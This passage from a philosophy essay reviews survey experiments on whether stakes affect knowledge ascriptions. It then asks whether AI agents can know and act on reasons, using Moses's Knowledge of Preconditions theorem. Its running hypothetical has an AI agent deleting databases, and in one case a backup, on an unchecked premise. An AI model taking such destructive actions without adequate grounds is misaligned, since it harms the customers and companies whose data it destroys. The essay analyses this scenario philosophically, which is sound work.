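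### Asking how much evidence is enough

Stories meant to keep the evidence fixed while the stakes change may not do so. In *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, Pinillos suggests that when a character named Bob claims to know something despite having so much to lose, readers may assume he has better evidence than the story mentions, such as that his bank rarely changes its hours. That assumption would hide any effect of the stakes.

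In 2012, Pinillos therefore asked a different question. Participants read about Peter, a student checking a paper for typos, and said how many times he has to proofread it "before he knows that there are no typos". A typo would hardly matter in the low-stakes version, but in the high-stakes version a single one would pull his grade below an important threshold. The median answer was two times when the stakes were low and five when they were high. This design is called evidence-seeking because participants say how much evidence the character still has to collect.

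Other researchers have replicated the result. Francis and colleagues wrote six stories of their own and asked 109 people such questions about them. In every story, participants asked for more checks when the stakes were higher, though in the two where lives were at risk, the number levelled off by the third of the four stakes levels. Porter, Barr and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both designs with 17 populations in 11 countries. They found an effect of stakes with the evidence-seeking question but not with the evidence-fixed one, so the conflict between earlier studies was probably not due to differences in who took part. They concluded that people's beliefs about how much evidence knowledge requires don't match how they attribute knowledge.

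Buckwalter and Schaffer replaced "knows" in Pinillos's question with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", and the effect persisted, even though Peter can hope that there are no typos without proofreading five times. They offer a simpler explanation, that the effect probably comes from the phrase "has to". A student with more to lose has to check more often, whether or not the extra checks affect what he knows. Gerken similarly proposes that people answer the easier question of how much evidence Peter should gather before acting.

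Francis and colleagues reply with a negative version of the question, which asked how many times Elaine "can" consult her checklist and still not know that she is making the vaccine correctly. This wording leaves out what she has to do, yet the answers still rose with the stakes in five of the six stories. The result is a reasonable answer to Buckwalter and Schaffer, but a weaker one to Gerken, because people could still have been thinking about when the vaccine would be safe to use. Francis and colleagues respond that a negated question makes people think harder, so they should be less likely to swap it for an easier one.

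Another possibility is that people expect Peter to take longer to make up his mind when he has more to lose, as Nagel's work on the need for closure would suggest. Pinillos tested this by telling participants that the character had formed the belief, and the effect remained. But Peter could still be less confident in that belief when his grade is at risk, and a purist could say that people are responding to his lower confidence.

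### Taking back a claim to know

Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, had people imagine claiming to know something and then asked whether they stood by the claim. In their bank story, you tell a colleague "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", because you were there on a Saturday three weeks ago. Your partner then phones. In the neutral version, the call is about dinner and watering the plants. In the high-stakes version, you learn that a very important bill is due and that it would be a disaster to find the bank closed. In a third version, your partner has seen a sign at another branch saying it no longer opens on Saturdays.

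This design has the advantage that participants make their own judgments about knowledge. In some earlier experiments, the character said "I know" when the stakes were low and "I don't know" when they were high. Turri found that people tend to agree with whatever characters say about their own knowledge, even when the stakes stay the same, so those experiments could appear to show a stakes effect that isn't there.

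Shurakov repeated the bank experiment with 100 people in each condition and added two variations. In one, the claim was that the participant's colleague Peter knew the bank would be open. In the other, participants first chose between saying "I know" and "I don't know", and only those who chose "I know" continued. The table shows the percentage who did not stand by the claim.

| Experiment | Neutral call | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
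|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou, proofreading | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, bank, repeated | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, claim about Peter | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, claim freely chosen | 6% | 43% | 95% |

These effects are far larger than those in experiments that hold the evidence fixed. In Shurakov's three experiments, Cramér's V for the difference between the neutral and high-stakes calls was between 0.42 and 0.51. The results in the last row also show that participants weren't just disowning a claim they had never accepted, since only 12% declined to say "I know" at the start and the stakes still had a strong effect on the rest.

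The experiment about Peter is hard for Stanley's view to explain. The bill is yours, so Peter has no more to lose after the call than before it. If only Peter's stakes affect what he knows, the call gives you no reason to change your mind about him, but 61% of people changed theirs. Contextualists predict this, because the speaker's stakes have risen. A defender of Stanley could say that people project their own worries onto Peter. Shurakov accepts that this is possible but thinks such projection needs a psychological explanation, which nobody has yet given for stakes.

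It is less clear that people who backed down thought the original claim was false. As Shurakov acknowledges, one can decline to stand by a claim without retracting it, and nobody asked participants whether the claim was true. When your partner has just described a looming disaster and asks whether you stand by what you said, answering "I do" is close to advising that you both rely on it. Someone could think that Peter knows and still not want to give that advice. Shurakov thinks Dinges and Zakkou's results count against such explanations, but asking participants directly whether the claim was true would be a better test.

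The high-stakes call also mentions the possibility that the bank will be closed, which might make people doubt the claim whatever the stakes. Shurakov reports that Dinges and Zakkou found that thinking of more ways to be wrong accounted for only part of the effect.

### Judgments about what someone may do

Stakes might also affect knowledge judgments indirectly, by changing what people think someone may do. Turri, Buckwalter and David Rose tested this in 2016, in experiments that Pinillos describes. Participants read about Jennifer, an intelligence officer writing a report on a foreign operative, Ivan. In the low-stakes version, a source tells her that Ivan has given up his diet and stopped jogging. In the high-stakes version, the source says he is selling weapons to a terrorist. Participants rated whether Jennifer should put this in her report and whether she knew it.

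The researchers then used an algorithm that searches for the causal structure that best fits people's answers. In both studies, it indicated that judgments about what Jennifer should write directly caused judgments about what she knew. Stakes affected knowledge judgments in only one study. These results are suggestive, but the algorithm has to infer causes from patterns in the answers. The two versions also concern different facts about Ivan, and people may find one easier to believe than the other.

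Pinillos tested the link more directly by adding two sentences to the story about Bob. At the end of the low-stakes version, participants read that the stakes were low and so, given Bob's evidence, it was appropriate for him and his wife to assume in their reasoning that the bank would be open. In the high-stakes version, they read that the stakes were high and that this assumption was not appropriate. Among participants who passed the comprehension checks, 35 of 49 said Bob knew in the low-stakes version, compared with 5 of 40 in the high-stakes version. Cramér's V was 0.58, about ten times the figure from the cross-cultural study.

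Pinillos concludes that people do connect knowledge with what someone may assume, but don't usually work out for themselves that higher stakes make an assumption inappropriate. Philosophers do, partly because they read the two bank cases side by side and already know what the debate is about. This would explain why Stanley's prediction seemed obvious to philosophers but failed in surveys. In *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, Alexander Jackson argues instead that survey participants feel too distant from the characters to be affected by what they stand to lose. But as Pinillos points out, it is hard to see how two extra sentences about what Bob may assume would make readers feel any closer to him.

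However, Pinillos's added sentences could easily give readers the unintended impression that Bob's evidence is poor, because they state that "based on Bob's evidence" he may not assume that the bank will be open. Purists agree that people with poor evidence lack knowledge. The stakes and the verdict on Bob's reasoning also changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A high-stakes version in which the assumption was appropriate would help separate them.

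### What the surveys can tell us about knowledge

Rose and colleagues accept that their results have little bearing on theories of knowledge that don't aim to explain how people ordinarily talk. The results do weaken the argument from the bank cases, which relies on ordinary speakers reacting as Stanley did. They do less damage to Fantl and McGrath's argument from deduction. A counterexample to its first premise would be someone who knows p but may not rely on it. The 82% who said that Bob knew when the stakes were high were not asked whether he could rely on the bank being open. If they thought he could, their answers are consistent with the premise.

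Pinillos's participants did have to consider both questions, and 35 of the 40 in the high-stakes group said that Bob didn't know. Pinillos does not make the comparison, but this is some evidence against Brown's verdict on the surgeon who stops to check the notes, because few people in the survey were willing to say that someone knew something but shouldn't rely on it. The low-stakes answers fit the other half of Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, which makes knowledge necessary. Most people who read that Bob could appropriately assume that the bank would be open inferred that he knew it would be, although 14 of 49 did not. Those 14 seem to have allowed him to reason from something he didn't know, as Neta and Gerken would.

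Even if knowledge judgments do follow the stakes, this would not establish pragmatic encroachment. Shurakov notes that the retraction results also fit contextualism and relativism, the view that whether a claim to know is true depends on the situation of the person assessing it. Purists can say that people confuse whether someone knows something with whether that person should check again. The opposite finding would not refute encroachment either, because if Pinillos is right, people can accept that knowledge depends on what one may assume without noticing that this makes it depend on the stakes.

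## Whether an AI agent can know, have reasons and have something at stake

The knowledge norm of action applies to an agent only if the agent can know propositions and treat them as reasons. Pragmatic encroachment makes a difference only if something is also at stake for the agent. So far we have treated the agent deciding whether to delete a database as we would a human administrator, but it isn't obvious that a program choosing commands knows anything or has anything to lose if customers' orders disappear.

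### Belief and knowledge in an AI system

On the usual view, knowing p requires believing p outright. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) defend an account of belief on which AI systems could have beliefs. They think a state is a belief mainly because of what it does, just as a hard drive is a hard drive because it stores data for a computer, whether it is made of metal platters or silicon chips. They suggest that a belief that p disposes an agent to reason and act in ways that make sense if p is true.

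An agent that writes "this is a test copy" in its plan and stops considering the chance of live orders seems to meet this condition. If it writes the same sentence but keeps looking for live orders, it may have only a high credence. We therefore can't tell from the sentence alone whether the agent believes p. Ma and Valton add that little in their argument would change if we said that current AI systems have only "belief-like states".

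Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when scientists attribute credences to language models, we should generally read those attributions literally, as claims that could be true or false. They think it is at least plausible that the models have credences, but they consider the current evidence inconclusive.

Some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) reports this dispute and suggests that a system's outputs could still be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, even if it does not understand truth. On this approach, we would ask how often the agent is right about such databases and could leave open whether it believes anything.

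Some accounts do not define knowledge as a kind of belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts several definitions of knowledge to language models, including one based on Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be analysed as belief plus further conditions. This view may not help an agent that has no beliefs, because Williamson still thinks that anyone who knows p believes p. Computer scientists often use a definition on which an agent knows p if p is true in every situation compatible with its information. This definition doesn't require belief or any other state of mind, but its requirement on information is strict. If the inventory could have had the same entry while the database was live, an agent that has read only the inventory does not know p.

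### Whether statistical grounds are enough

A language model learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to produce text. One might argue that its grounds for any proposition are therefore statistical, like those of someone who believes a lottery ticket will lose, and that it never knows anything.

The closest published arguments concern what people can know from a system's outputs. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) discusses a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients come from different datasets, and the model learns to rely partly on the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if the model is usually right, its users may not know that a patient has Covid when it classifies the patient as infected.

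Vandenburgh compares this with a court case about a bus crash in which the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. That evidence doesn't seem to be enough to end the inquiry or punish the company. Citing Hawthorne and Stanley, Vandenburgh says a common explanation is that ending an inquiry and punishing someone both require knowledge. A model can also be accurate just because one answer is usually right. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. Similarly, if 98 out of 100 databases are test copies, an agent that calls every database a test copy is right 98% of the time without examining any of them.

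Holm (2023) makes a similar argument in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner did not. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most scholars think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that basis. Yet they would generally accept a conviction based on an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. Holm thinks many algorithmic predictions are like the 99% figure. When a well-calibrated model scores a loan applicant's likelihood of repaying at 9 out of 10, the score means that nine out of ten people with similar recorded features repay their loans.

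These cases make it doubtful that an agent can know p when its only ground is a statistic. But they don't show that all of a language model's beliefs rest only on statistics. An eyewitness presumably also learned to recognise people from many examples, and is sometimes wrong. Training explains how an agent became able to read a file, but once the agent has read it, its evidence for p is what the file contains.

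### Reading a configuration file

Suppose the agent opens the database's configuration file and finds the setting "environment: test". Whether this is better evidence than a statistic depends on what is wrong with statistical evidence, and philosophers disagree about that.

One proposal Holm describes is Martin Smith's idea of normic support. Evidence gives a belief this kind of support if we would need an explanation for the belief turning out to be false. If a screen looks green to you but is actually blue, there must be some explanation, such as strange lighting or a problem with your eyes. If you can't see the screen and know only that a random process had a 999 in 1,000 chance of making it green, its being blue would need no explanation. The configuration file is more like seeing the screen, because if the database were live, we would want to know why the file listed it as a test copy.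 If we knew only that 98 of 100 databases were test copies, we would need no explanation for a particular one being live.

Another proposal is that good evidence is sensitive, meaning that one wouldn't have had it if p were false. If the prisoner were innocent, an honest eyewitness wouldn't have accused him, but 99 of the 100 prisoners would still have attacked the guard. The configuration file is sensitive evidence if engineers would have changed the setting before putting live orders in the database. A third proposal requires safety, meaning that the agent couldn't easily have been wrong.

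Zhao (2026), in *Solving the Lottery Problem*, argues that our judgments about lottery beliefs do not consistently follow safety or sensitivity, and turns instead to explanationism, roughly the view that someone knows p only if the fact that p helps explain why they believe it. The agent's belief based on the configuration file could meet this condition too. If an engineer wrote the setting because the database was a test copy, that fact helps explain why the agent believes it is one.

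So an agent that reads the file can avoid the problem with lottery tickets. But it directly observes only the setting, which may be out of date, like the inventory entry in the earlier Gettier case. The database's access log would usually be better evidence, because new orders would appear in it as they arrived.

A tool's output may also be a guess that looks like an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent frameworks, the software connecting a model to its tools, erase the distinction between observed and generated information. Suppose an agent calls a tool named "check environment", which asks another language model to guess the type of environment from the database's name. The tool returns "test", just as it might after reading the configuration file. The paper compares this kind of failure to a Gettier case, because the system treats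 a proposition as knowledge although nothing connects its justification to what makes it true.

Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, concludes more generally that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so people cannot gain knowledge by trusting it. This seems right for a model that answers an obscure question from memory and could easily have made something up. It is less convincing for an agent that has just read the relevant file, because the agent may be very unlikely to misreport a one-word setting.

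Vandenburgh gives reasons to judge safety case by case. A model that recognises gulls by the water behind them gives unsafe answers, because it would also have called a warbler a gull against the same background. But a model can use an irrelevant feature and still give safe answers. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to report x. It calculates x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the result from 1 to 1.3, but y never changes the answer.

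Safety also depends on where people use the model. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe answers where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because it could easily have given the same answer about a patient with SARS. Similarly, Vandenburgh says that the possibility of someone deliberately fooling the model makes its answers unsafe only if such an attack is likely in the actual environment. An agent might therefore know p from a configuration file that only two engineers can edit, but not from an identical file that any visitor to a website can change.

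### The objection from accuracy

One could reply that we should care about accuracy instead of the type of evidence. Holm discusses an argument by David Enoch and colleagues, who ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. One convicts people only on evidence of the right kind, while the other also accepts other kinds but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second.

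Holm answers that giving someone a loan or a medical examination expresses a judgment that this individual merits it, and that such a judgment needs evidence that can justify a belief about the individual. But Holm accepts that this requirement is only one consideration among several. Strictly applied, it would rule out automated screening for a diabetic eye disease even if the system were as accurate as human experts and could reach more patients, a result Holm finds hard to accept.

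The objection from accuracy seems stronger in the database case. Deleting a database doesn't express a judgment about what anyone deserves, and a company choosing between two agents would presumably want the one that destroys fewer live databases. The knowledge norm doesn't forbid this choice, because the company can reason from known error rates.

### Whether an AI agent can have reasons

Hawthorne and Stanley briefly consider artifacts when they discuss whether creatures without a concept of chance can act for reasons. They note, as Daniel Dennett and others have, that we can predict what many ordinary artifacts will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. For example, we might say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it "thinks" the room is cold. They would not conclude from this that the artifact has reasons for acting, or that we can properly ask what it ought to treat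 as a reason.

If this is also true of AI agents, the knowledge norm does not apply to them. But Hawthorne and Stanley only deny that successful prediction is enough for having reasons. They don't say what would be enough, and an AI agent has capacities that a thermostat lacks.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from results. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has some of these to a small degree. Current AI agents have more, since they can form and compare plans and set their own intermediate goals. Chai and Railton also list capacities found in more sophisticated agents, such as regulating one's conduct in light of norms. This capacity seems especially relevant to the knowledge norm because an agent that has it, unlike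 a thermostat, could drop a premise from its plan when it notices that it hasn't checked it.

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed a more demanding view of reasons. Sellars held that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom added that this standing is social. If Alice tells Bob that it will rain, she commits herself to backing up the claim if he asks. She also entitles Bob to rely on it, so he can cancel a barbecue and, if anyone objects, refer them to her.

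Some philosophers have used this account to argue that AI systems are not yet in the space of reasons. People use the outputs of a book recommender or a skin lesion classifier as premises, much as Bob uses Alice's claim. But these philosophers think such systems cannot take on commitments, because the systems cannot understand themselves as answerable to anyone. The philosophers therefore regard current systems as very sophisticated tools, though they accept that future systems might be different.

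A weakness of this argument is that its examples are systems that cannot discuss their outputs. An engineer can ask a current AI agent why it plans to delete a database, point out that the configuration file is two years old, and get a revised plan. But an agent may be able to produce a justification without being committed to it. The disagreement seems to be about whether commitment requires more than a stable disposition to defend a claim, withdraw it when the defence fails, and correct what depended on it.

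Someone who accepts Ma and Valton's functional account of belief could say that this disposition is enough. Ma and Valton discuss beliefs rather than reasons, but we can extend their account by saying that p is the agent's reason for deleting the database if a belief-like state that p guides the deletion in the right way. This is compatible with Hawthorne and Stanley's remark, because it appeals to what produces the behaviour and not just to whether we can predict it. It also lets us distinguish a premise that led the agent to delete the database from one that it only mentioned afterwards. But it is hard to say what guidance "in the right way" involves without implying that thermostats have reasons too, since their internal states also guide what they do.

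### Applying the norm to designers and deployers

If AI agents can't have reasons, the knowledge norm could still apply to the people who build and use them. Ma and Valton say that, for now, an AI system's designers or deployers will generally be the ones morally responsible for its beliefs and actions. They don't discuss the knowledge norm, but we can apply their suggestion to it in more than one way.

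On a strict version, a company should not let an agent delete a database unless someone at the company is in a position to know that the database is a test copy. This is close to Vandenburgh's condition for trusting an algorithm, that its users are in a position to know its outputs are correct. Staff would not have to check each database themselves if they could gain this knowledge by relying on a suitable agent.

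A weaker version lets the company reason from facts about the agent's record. Suppose the company knows from testing that the agent is right about 99.9% of the databases it identifies as test copies. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, the company may treat this as a reason for using the agent if the possible losses are small enough. Nobody then has to know that any particular database is a test copy. But the company must know that the figure holds where it uses the agent, and the example of the Covid detector and SARS suggests that tests done elsewhere may not give it that knowledge.

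These versions also change who needs an excuse. If an agent deletes live orders because someone secretly altered a configuration file, the company would have an excuse if it had tested the agent carefully and protected the file, but not if it had done neither.

### Whose losses count

Suppose the agent has no interests of its own, so it is no worse off if it deletes live orders. On a very literal reading of Stanley's view, the relevant stakes are those of the person whose knowledge is in question. Nothing would then be at stake for the agent, so rising stakes could never remove its knowledge. It could know that a database is a test copy on evidence that would not be enough for a human administrator who might lose their job over a mistake.

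This result is implausible, and a defender of pragmatic encroachment need not accept it. The patient's kidney is part of what is at stake when Brown's surgeon decides which side to operate on, even though the surgeon would not lose a kidney herself. We similarly expect an administrator to consider the company's losses. An AI agent could have stakes in this sense if it acts on someone's behalf. Chai and Railton point out that human operators mostly set the goals of current AI agents.

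We then have to decide whose losses to include. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to free some storage, and the database has a 0.995 probability of being a test copy. As before, deleting a test copy is worth 1. If the database is live, the engineer loses 9 in repair time, the company loses another 90 in sales, and customers who were relying on their orders lose another 900.

| Losses included | Total loss | Action threshold | Expected value of deleting |
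|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 9 | 0.900 | 0.95 |
| Engineer and company | 99 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| Engineer, company and customers | 999 | 0.999 | −4.00 |

If we count only the engineer's and the company's losses, the agent meets Fantl and McGrath's condition and may know that the database is a test copy. If we also count the customers' losses, the agent fails the condition, so it doesn't know this.

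If the stakes depended only on the goals the company gave the agent, the company could give the agent more knowledge by telling it to ignore the customers, even though the agent would have no better evidence about the database. Counting harm to other people, whether or not the agent's goals mention it, would avoid this problem.

### Moral encroachment and COMPAS

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect the status of a belief. Ma and Valton propose that AI beliefs could or should be subject to both moral and pragmatic encroachment. They mainly ask whether a system ought to form or output a belief, not whether it has knowledge. On the version they favour, a system needs more evidence before forming a belief when the practical or moral stakes are higher.

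One of Ma and Valton's examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, scored 3. Ma and Valton suggest that the scoring method should take into account practical considerations, such as a longer sentence, and moral ones, such as discrimination. They think this might have made the scores less biased and perhaps more accurate.

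Some philosophers also think a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if nobody acts on it. Ma and Valton disagree about whether this applies to Borden. One thinks the score itself wronged her, while the other does not find this intuitive if nobody ever learned of the score or acted on it.

The COMPAS case is not very strong evidence for encroachment, because purists can criticise the scores too. They can say that the two records did not support such a high score for Borden and such a low one for Prater. A better test would be a case in which the score fits the evidence but would do serious harm if wrong.

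Ma and Valton's medical example is closer to this. Suppose an algorithm gives one patient a 75% probability of having flu and another a 75% probability of having prostate cancer. They think the algorithm should require stronger evidence for the cancer belief. A review of symptoms may be enough for flu, while the cancer patient might need a blood test, a scan and a biopsy. The probability could stay at 75% after these tests, but the algorithm would become more confident in that figure. They also think the evidence needed depends on the intended use. A system that makes life-or-death decisions alone should need more evidence than one that advises doctors, and a public symptom-checking website should need less than either.

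But serious diseases may not always call for more evidence. The evidence an algorithm needs for "this patient has cancer" seems to depend on what someone will do with the answer. If the decision is whether to operate, a false diagnosis could do great harm, so the algorithm should need strong evidence. Fairly weak evidence should be enough for ordering a scan, because the greater danger there is missing a cancer.

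### One prediction and many decisions

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. As the Prindle Institute (2021) notes in a discussion of machine learning, there is always a gap between finite evidence and the conclusion someone draws from it. Richard Rudner argued that scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that there is no single answer to how bad it is to accept a hypothesis mistakenly, because the same hypothesis is relevant to many choices and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. He thought scientists should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave decisions to the people who have to make them.

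Genin and Zezulka, in *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, apply Jeffrey's point to algorithms that predict whether someone who has recently lost a job will be unemployed for a long time. In Flanders, people at high risk get priority for help. A scheme in Austria directs most support to a middle group and offers little to people with very good or very bad prospects. Suppose a developer wants to avoid widening the gap between men's and women's employment, but doesn't know which policy the government will choose. Overestimating a woman's risk could give her priority under the Flemish policy but leave her with little support under the Austrian one, so the developer can't tell whether overestimating or underestimating her risk would be worse.

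Ma and Valton's proposal works best when a system has one intended use, which is a serious problem for building encroachment into a general-purpose model. A company that trains a language model doesn't know whether someone will use the model's answer about a database to label a diagram or to delete the orders. Stakes can therefore affect what the model may rely on only when someone uses it.

Genin and Zezulka also describe cases in which an accurate prediction leads to harm. An algorithm in Pittsburgh learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to decide who could go home, the result could have been disastrous. Demanding more evidence wouldn't have helped, since the prediction was correct. The doctors needed to know a different proposition,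 about how likely these patients were to die without intensive care.

### Several practical situations at once

Jeffrey's point concerns one hypothesis used in many decisions. Encroachment faces a related puzzle when one person is in several practical situations at once. Kim's *Knowledge, reasoning, and deliberation* discusses DeRose's example of Jane, a healthy young academic walking to an office to sign up for free life insurance. A friend phones and idly asks where she will be next year, and Jane says she will be back at work. She seems not to know that she will survive the year, since otherwise she would have no reason to get insurance. But she also seems to know it, since she can tell her friend that she will be back.

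Kim replies that the relevant situation is the one Jane is deliberating about. Jane has already decided to get the insurance and is now deciding only what to say to her friend, so during the call she does know that she will survive. Kim conjectures that people, though they can do two things at once, are "serial, not parallel, deliberators" who consciously consider one question at a time.

Baron Reed offers a harder case. A researcher asks you a question about Roman history under two arrangements. Under the first, you get a jelly bean for a correct answer and a very painful shock for a wrong one. Under the second, you get $1,000 for a correct answer and a mild slap on the wrist for a wrong one. You may decline to answer under either. If you are confident but not certain, you should answer only for the $1,000. Kim treats this as a single decision with four options. If you could take the answer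 for granted, you should answer under both arrangements. Since you shouldn't, Kim concludes that you don't know the answer.

Kim discusses humans, but the puzzle is more acute for a language model that runs in thousands of conversations at once. Suppose the model has read the same configuration file in two conversations. In one it is labelling a diagram of a company's servers, and in the other it is deciding whether to delete one of the databases. If the model is a single subject, it deliberates about both questions at the same time, so we cannot use Kim's answer about Jane. If we instead combine the decisions, as Kim does in Reed's case, the model might fail to know what to write on the diagram because of a possible deletion in an unrelated conversation. With enough conversations, something important would nearly always be at stake in one of them, and the model would know very little in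 any of them.

It seems better to treat the model in each conversation as a separate agent, with its own evidence and stakes. One agent could then know that the database is a test copy while the other does not. Encroachment already implies that two human colleagues who have read the same file can differ in this way when they have different decisions to make.

A difficulty remains if these agents share notes. The agent labelling the diagram might record "this is a test copy", which it knows because so little depends on it. The agent considering the deletion could then treat this as settled, as the agent in the earlier example did before deleting the backup. Jeffrey would advise recording the probability instead, and recording the evidence would also help.

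## A proof that a reliable agent must know the conditions of its actions

Whether or not an AI agent has beliefs or reasons, its designers may want to guarantee, for example, that it deletes data only when the data is not live. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves that if an agent performs an action only when some condition holds, however events unfold, then it performs the action only when it knows that the condition holds. Moses calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. It comes from the theory of distributed systems, which studies how computers and other agents work together when each has only part of the relevant information.

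One of Moses's examples is a bank whose cash machines must pay out only to customers in good credit. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but one day the machine cannot reach the bank's computers and refuses to pay her. Paying her would have done no harm, but if the machine paid customers while it was cut off, it could also pay someone whose account was empty, because it could not tell the two apart. The bank's rule does not mention knowledge, but to follow it the machine has to know that a customer is in good credit before it pays.

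### Runs, local states and knowledge

A run is one complete history of a system, and a point is one moment in a run. In one run of a company's servers, an engineer lists a database as a test copy on Monday, and an AI agent reads the list on Tuesday. In another run, the same events occur, but a second engineer moves live orders into the database between them.

An agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment and could use to choose what to do. For the cash machine, this might be the customer's card details and any messages from the bank. For an agent built on a language model, it would include its instructions and the results of its tool calls, but not the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

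Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. The agent knows a condition ψ (psi) if ψ is true at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces this way of modelling knowledge back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The cash machine does not know that Alice is in good credit, because there is another run in which it has the same card details and no connection, but her account is empty.

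What an agent knows in this sense can depend on how others behave. Moses imagines four computers in a row, each starting with a number. The first must print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it 100. If each computer reports only its own number, the first doesn't know that 100 is the largest, since a computer further along might have 150. But if each passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the first can know this from the same message. Similarly, an inventory entry can rule out live orders only if engineers always update the inventory before moving any.

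### The proof

The theorem assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action, so if the agent acts at one point, it also acts at every other point where it has the same local state. Moses calls such actions "conscious", although they do not require consciousness in the ordinary sense.

Suppose that the agent's action meets this assumption, and that ψ is true at every point in every possible run at which the agent acts. The proof that the agent always knows ψ when it acts is short:

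1. Suppose the agent acts at some point without knowing ψ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point at which the agent has the same local state and ψ is false.
3. Since its local state determines whether it acts, the agent acts at that point too.
4. The agent therefore acts when ψ is false, which contradicts the assumption that ψ is true whenever it acts.

An agent meets the assumption if it follows a fixed rule from local states to actions and can act at every time step, whatever it is made of and however it communicates. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the principle for a setting of this kind. The assumption can fail in asynchronous systems, where agents don't share a clock and something outside an agent's local state may determine when it can act. Moses says the theorem does not cover these systems as stated, but that variants of it do.

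The theorem makes knowledge necessary but not sufficient for acting. For example, an agent that never deletes anything trivially satisfies the guarantee that it never deletes live data.

### What the database agent needs

We can apply the theorem to the agent deciding whether to delete a database, though Moses does not discuss AI agents. Let ψ be "this database holds no live data", and suppose for now that the agent's local state determines what it deletes.

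If the agent deletes the database after reading only the inventory, it also deletes the database in any run where an engineer has moved live orders there and forgotten to update the inventory entry, because the agent's local state is the same in both cases. An agent that must never delete live data therefore cannot delete the database based on the inventory alone, even if engineers rarely forget to update it.

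Even if the access log shows no orders, there may be a run in which the first order arrives after the agent reads the log and before it deletes the database. To rule this out, the agent might have to lock the database against new orders before checking it. As with the cash machine, the guarantee also means that the agent will leave alone some test copies it could have deleted safely.

The theorem also bears on Littlejohn's norm, which allows an agent to rely on a justified belief that is true only by luck. Suppose an agent is certain to meet this norm's requirement of truth, so that in every possible run it relies on p only when p is true. If its local state determines when it relies on p, the theorem applies just as it does to deleting a database, and the agent must know p in Moses's sense when it does so. Designers therefore could not build an agent that was certain to follow Littlejohn's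 weaker norm without also giving it this kind of knowledge. This does not refute Littlejohn, who requires only that p be true on the occasion in question.

### Which runs count

Knowledge in Moses's sense involves no belief or justification. In one of his examples, a switch in the "off" position knows that a bedside lamp is not lit. But if the bulb has burnt out or another part has failed in some possible run, a switch in the "on" position does not know that the lamp is lit.

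As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, this approach also assumes perfect reasoning, so an agent knows everything that follows from its information, whether or not it has worked it out. An AI agent with thousands of files could know that a database holds no live data without having put the relevant facts together. Moses therefore says that designers must both get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it.

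The lamp example also shows that what an agent knows depends on which runs we count as possible. A company could make its agent "know" that a database is a test copy by leaving out of its model every run in which an engineer forgets to update the inventory, but the agent would be just as likely to destroy live orders as before. Weatherson uses what a decision maker knows to settle which possibilities they may ignore, whereas Moses's definition requires us to settle which possibilities to include before we can say what the agent knows.

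An agent may know very little if we include enough runs. In *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019) study systems in which some agents can malfunction in any way, including by recording events that never happened. An agent in such a system cannot tell a false record from a real one or establish that it is working correctly. Kuznets and colleagues conclude that requiring an agent to know that an event happened before acting on it is too demanding. They replace knowledge with a weaker state they call "hope", which is roughly belief on the assumption that one is working correctly. Extra sources can help an agent deal with errors in other agents. If up to two of the agents reporting directly to it could be faulty, it needs at least three matching reports.

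AI agents seem to be in a similar position, since a language model can misread a file and a tool can return a guess. If we count every run with such errors, the agent may have no local state that rules out live data, and it could satisfy the guarantee only by deleting nothing.

### Agents that act partly at random

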